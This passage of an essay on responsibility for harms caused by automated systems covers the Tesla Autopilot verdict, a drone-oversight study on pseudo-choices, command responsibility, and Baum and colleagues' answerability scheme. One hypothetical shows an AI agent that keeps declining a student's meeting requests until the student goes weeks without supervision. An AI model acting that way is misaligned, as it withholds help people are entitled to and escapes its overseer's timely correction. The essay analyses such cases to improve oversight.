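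McGee settled with the plaintiffs, but Tesla went to trial and argued that he was 100 per cent to blame, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee's share is about $86 million.

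The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of repaying a loss, so they are separate from the $129 million awarded for the loss. A jury can therefore find McGee responsible for most of the loss and still decide that Tesla deserves severe punishment.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and emphasises that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. McGee's larger share of the responsibility does not show that Tesla behaved well, just as the operator's delay does not show that the dispenser's engineer did. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would be a good reason to cancel the award if true.

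The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. Tesla wants the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot had defects and that McGee had a false impression of its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If Tesla did mislead McGee, he has a partial excuse for trusting the car, and Tesla is to blame for misleading him.

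This jury treated Tesla more harshly than Awad and colleagues might have predicted. A single verdict is weak evidence about juries in general, and the appeals court may still overturn it.

### When the machine limits the operator's choices

A company can also change how responsible an operator feels by changing what her console lets her do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analysed answers from 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which a problem arose, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine flights it always left the correct one. In the last flight every action led to a crash, and the researchers then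 asked participants how responsible they felt.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. But those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they thought the developer was. So the people who felt less responsible did not simply pass the missing share to the developer, though one would expect them to if they thought of responsibility as a fixed total. The results for the AI itself are less clear, since the abstract reports no difference between the groups but the analysis finds one.

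The group with one action also made better and faster decisions, because the AI had removed every wrong answer. A hospital could therefore make its dispenser safer by restricting the operator's choices, but she might then feel like a spectator. Worse, the finding about two actions suggests that a company could give an operator a second button that achieves nothing, so that she still feels responsible and looks responsible to everyone else. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say that overseers without real influence can become scapegoats.

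The experiment measured only how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. The participants had no special training and knew that the drone was simulated. Those in every group could reject all the available actions, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, perhaps because this could not save the drone. An operator on the ward who sees only "continue" on her screen may feel that she has no choice even when there is a working stop button on the wall behind her.

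### Managers who forbid or discourage stops

A manager can prolong a delay by calling the operator at 10:10 and forbidding her to stop the machine, or by having spent the past year reprimanding operators whose stops turned out to be unnecessary. In the first case he uses his authority to continue the overdoses, and he is to blame for that whether or not she should have disobeyed him. The second case is harder to judge, because he never asked anyone to leave a faulty machine running.

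International criminal law can hold superiors responsible for crimes they did not order but failed to prevent. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops, who had committed atrocities in the Philippines. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, partly because American attacks had destroyed much of Yamashita's ability to control his troops.

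The modern doctrine of *command responsibility* gives more weight to Murphy's concern. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for his forces' crimes if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them or report them for investigation. Actual control matters more than rank. In 1998 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić over crimes at the Čelebići prison camp because he ran the camp in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who held senior posts in the area but had no authority over the guards.

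The same conditions help in judging a hospital manager. He controls how operators work, and he should know that people who fear a reprimand will hesitate. If he hears that operators let alarms ring and does nothing, he shares responsibility for the next delay. The Statute sets a more lenient standard for civilian superiors, who are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. There is little moral reason to apply that standard to the manager, because finding out whether his staff feel able to stop a dangerous machine is part of his job. Since Robodebt, senior officials should also know that subordinates may keep bad news to themselves.

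The manager's blame does not reduce the operator's. A soldier who commits a crime is still guilty when his commander is guilty too, and the soldier in Bo's example who watches a weapon approach a bus must still call it off. At most, pressure from the manager gives the operator a partial excuse.

Command responsibility also requires a subordinate to commit a crime, which a dispenser does not do. The doctrine therefore fits a manager who tolerates slow operators better than one who buys a dangerous machine. Miller's view covers the second manager, because he argues that commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon are morally responsible for unjust harm if they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

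### Answering for a machine without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to make sure that somebody always has to answer, even when nobody is to blame. They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out long series of actions for a user. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every message, but she might notice a problem too late if she only reviewed its overall record. For instance, the agent might decline a student's meeting requests, each time for a sensible reason, until the student has had no supervision for weeks.

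Their solution is for the person in charge to specify in advance the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must hand a decision to a human. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these limits. She is answerable for any harm of the kind her role requires her to guard against, whether or not she was at fault. The student can demand an explanation, and the head of the group, like the neighbour who dented the car, can be blamed only if she has no good answer.

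On the ward, this person might be a head of pharmacy whose job, months ago, was to set the dispenser's dose limits and program it to stop and call the operator if it exceeded them. If he set sensible limits and an unforeseeable fault bypasses them at 9:50, he owes the patient an explanation but is not to blame. If he forgot to include the instruction to stop, he may be to blame. If he included it and the software failed to follow it, the maker is answerable as well. Baum and colleagues think that several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so the family can expect a full explanation from each of them.

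The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity: preventing a harm as it happens and taking precautions beforehand. The head of pharmacy could not have stopped the overdose at 9:50, but he had months to take precautions against overdoses. This reply is convincing for overdoses, because guarding against them was the point of his job, but less so for a kind of harm nobody had imagined, since he could not have taken precautions against it. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms within a person's role, so there may still be nobody answerable for harms outside everyone's role.

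Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that the arrangement could give a false impression of control. A hospital could write impressive limits and file the inspection reports without ever changing a dose. Requiring somebody to explain the limits makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it. An explanation may also seem a poor substitute for compensation, and they do not say who should pay.

A more serious difficulty is that their account assumes one person in charge. It leaves out cases where several people share oversight or an organisation is in charge, and both are true of a hospital. They also recognise that an employer may dictate much of what the person in charge can write. If the hospital's directors decide the limits and the head of pharmacy merely signs them, making him answerable without fault could turn him into another moral crumple zone. He would have to explain decisions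 he did not make, while the directors who made them would not. The patients should be able to demand answers from the directors too.
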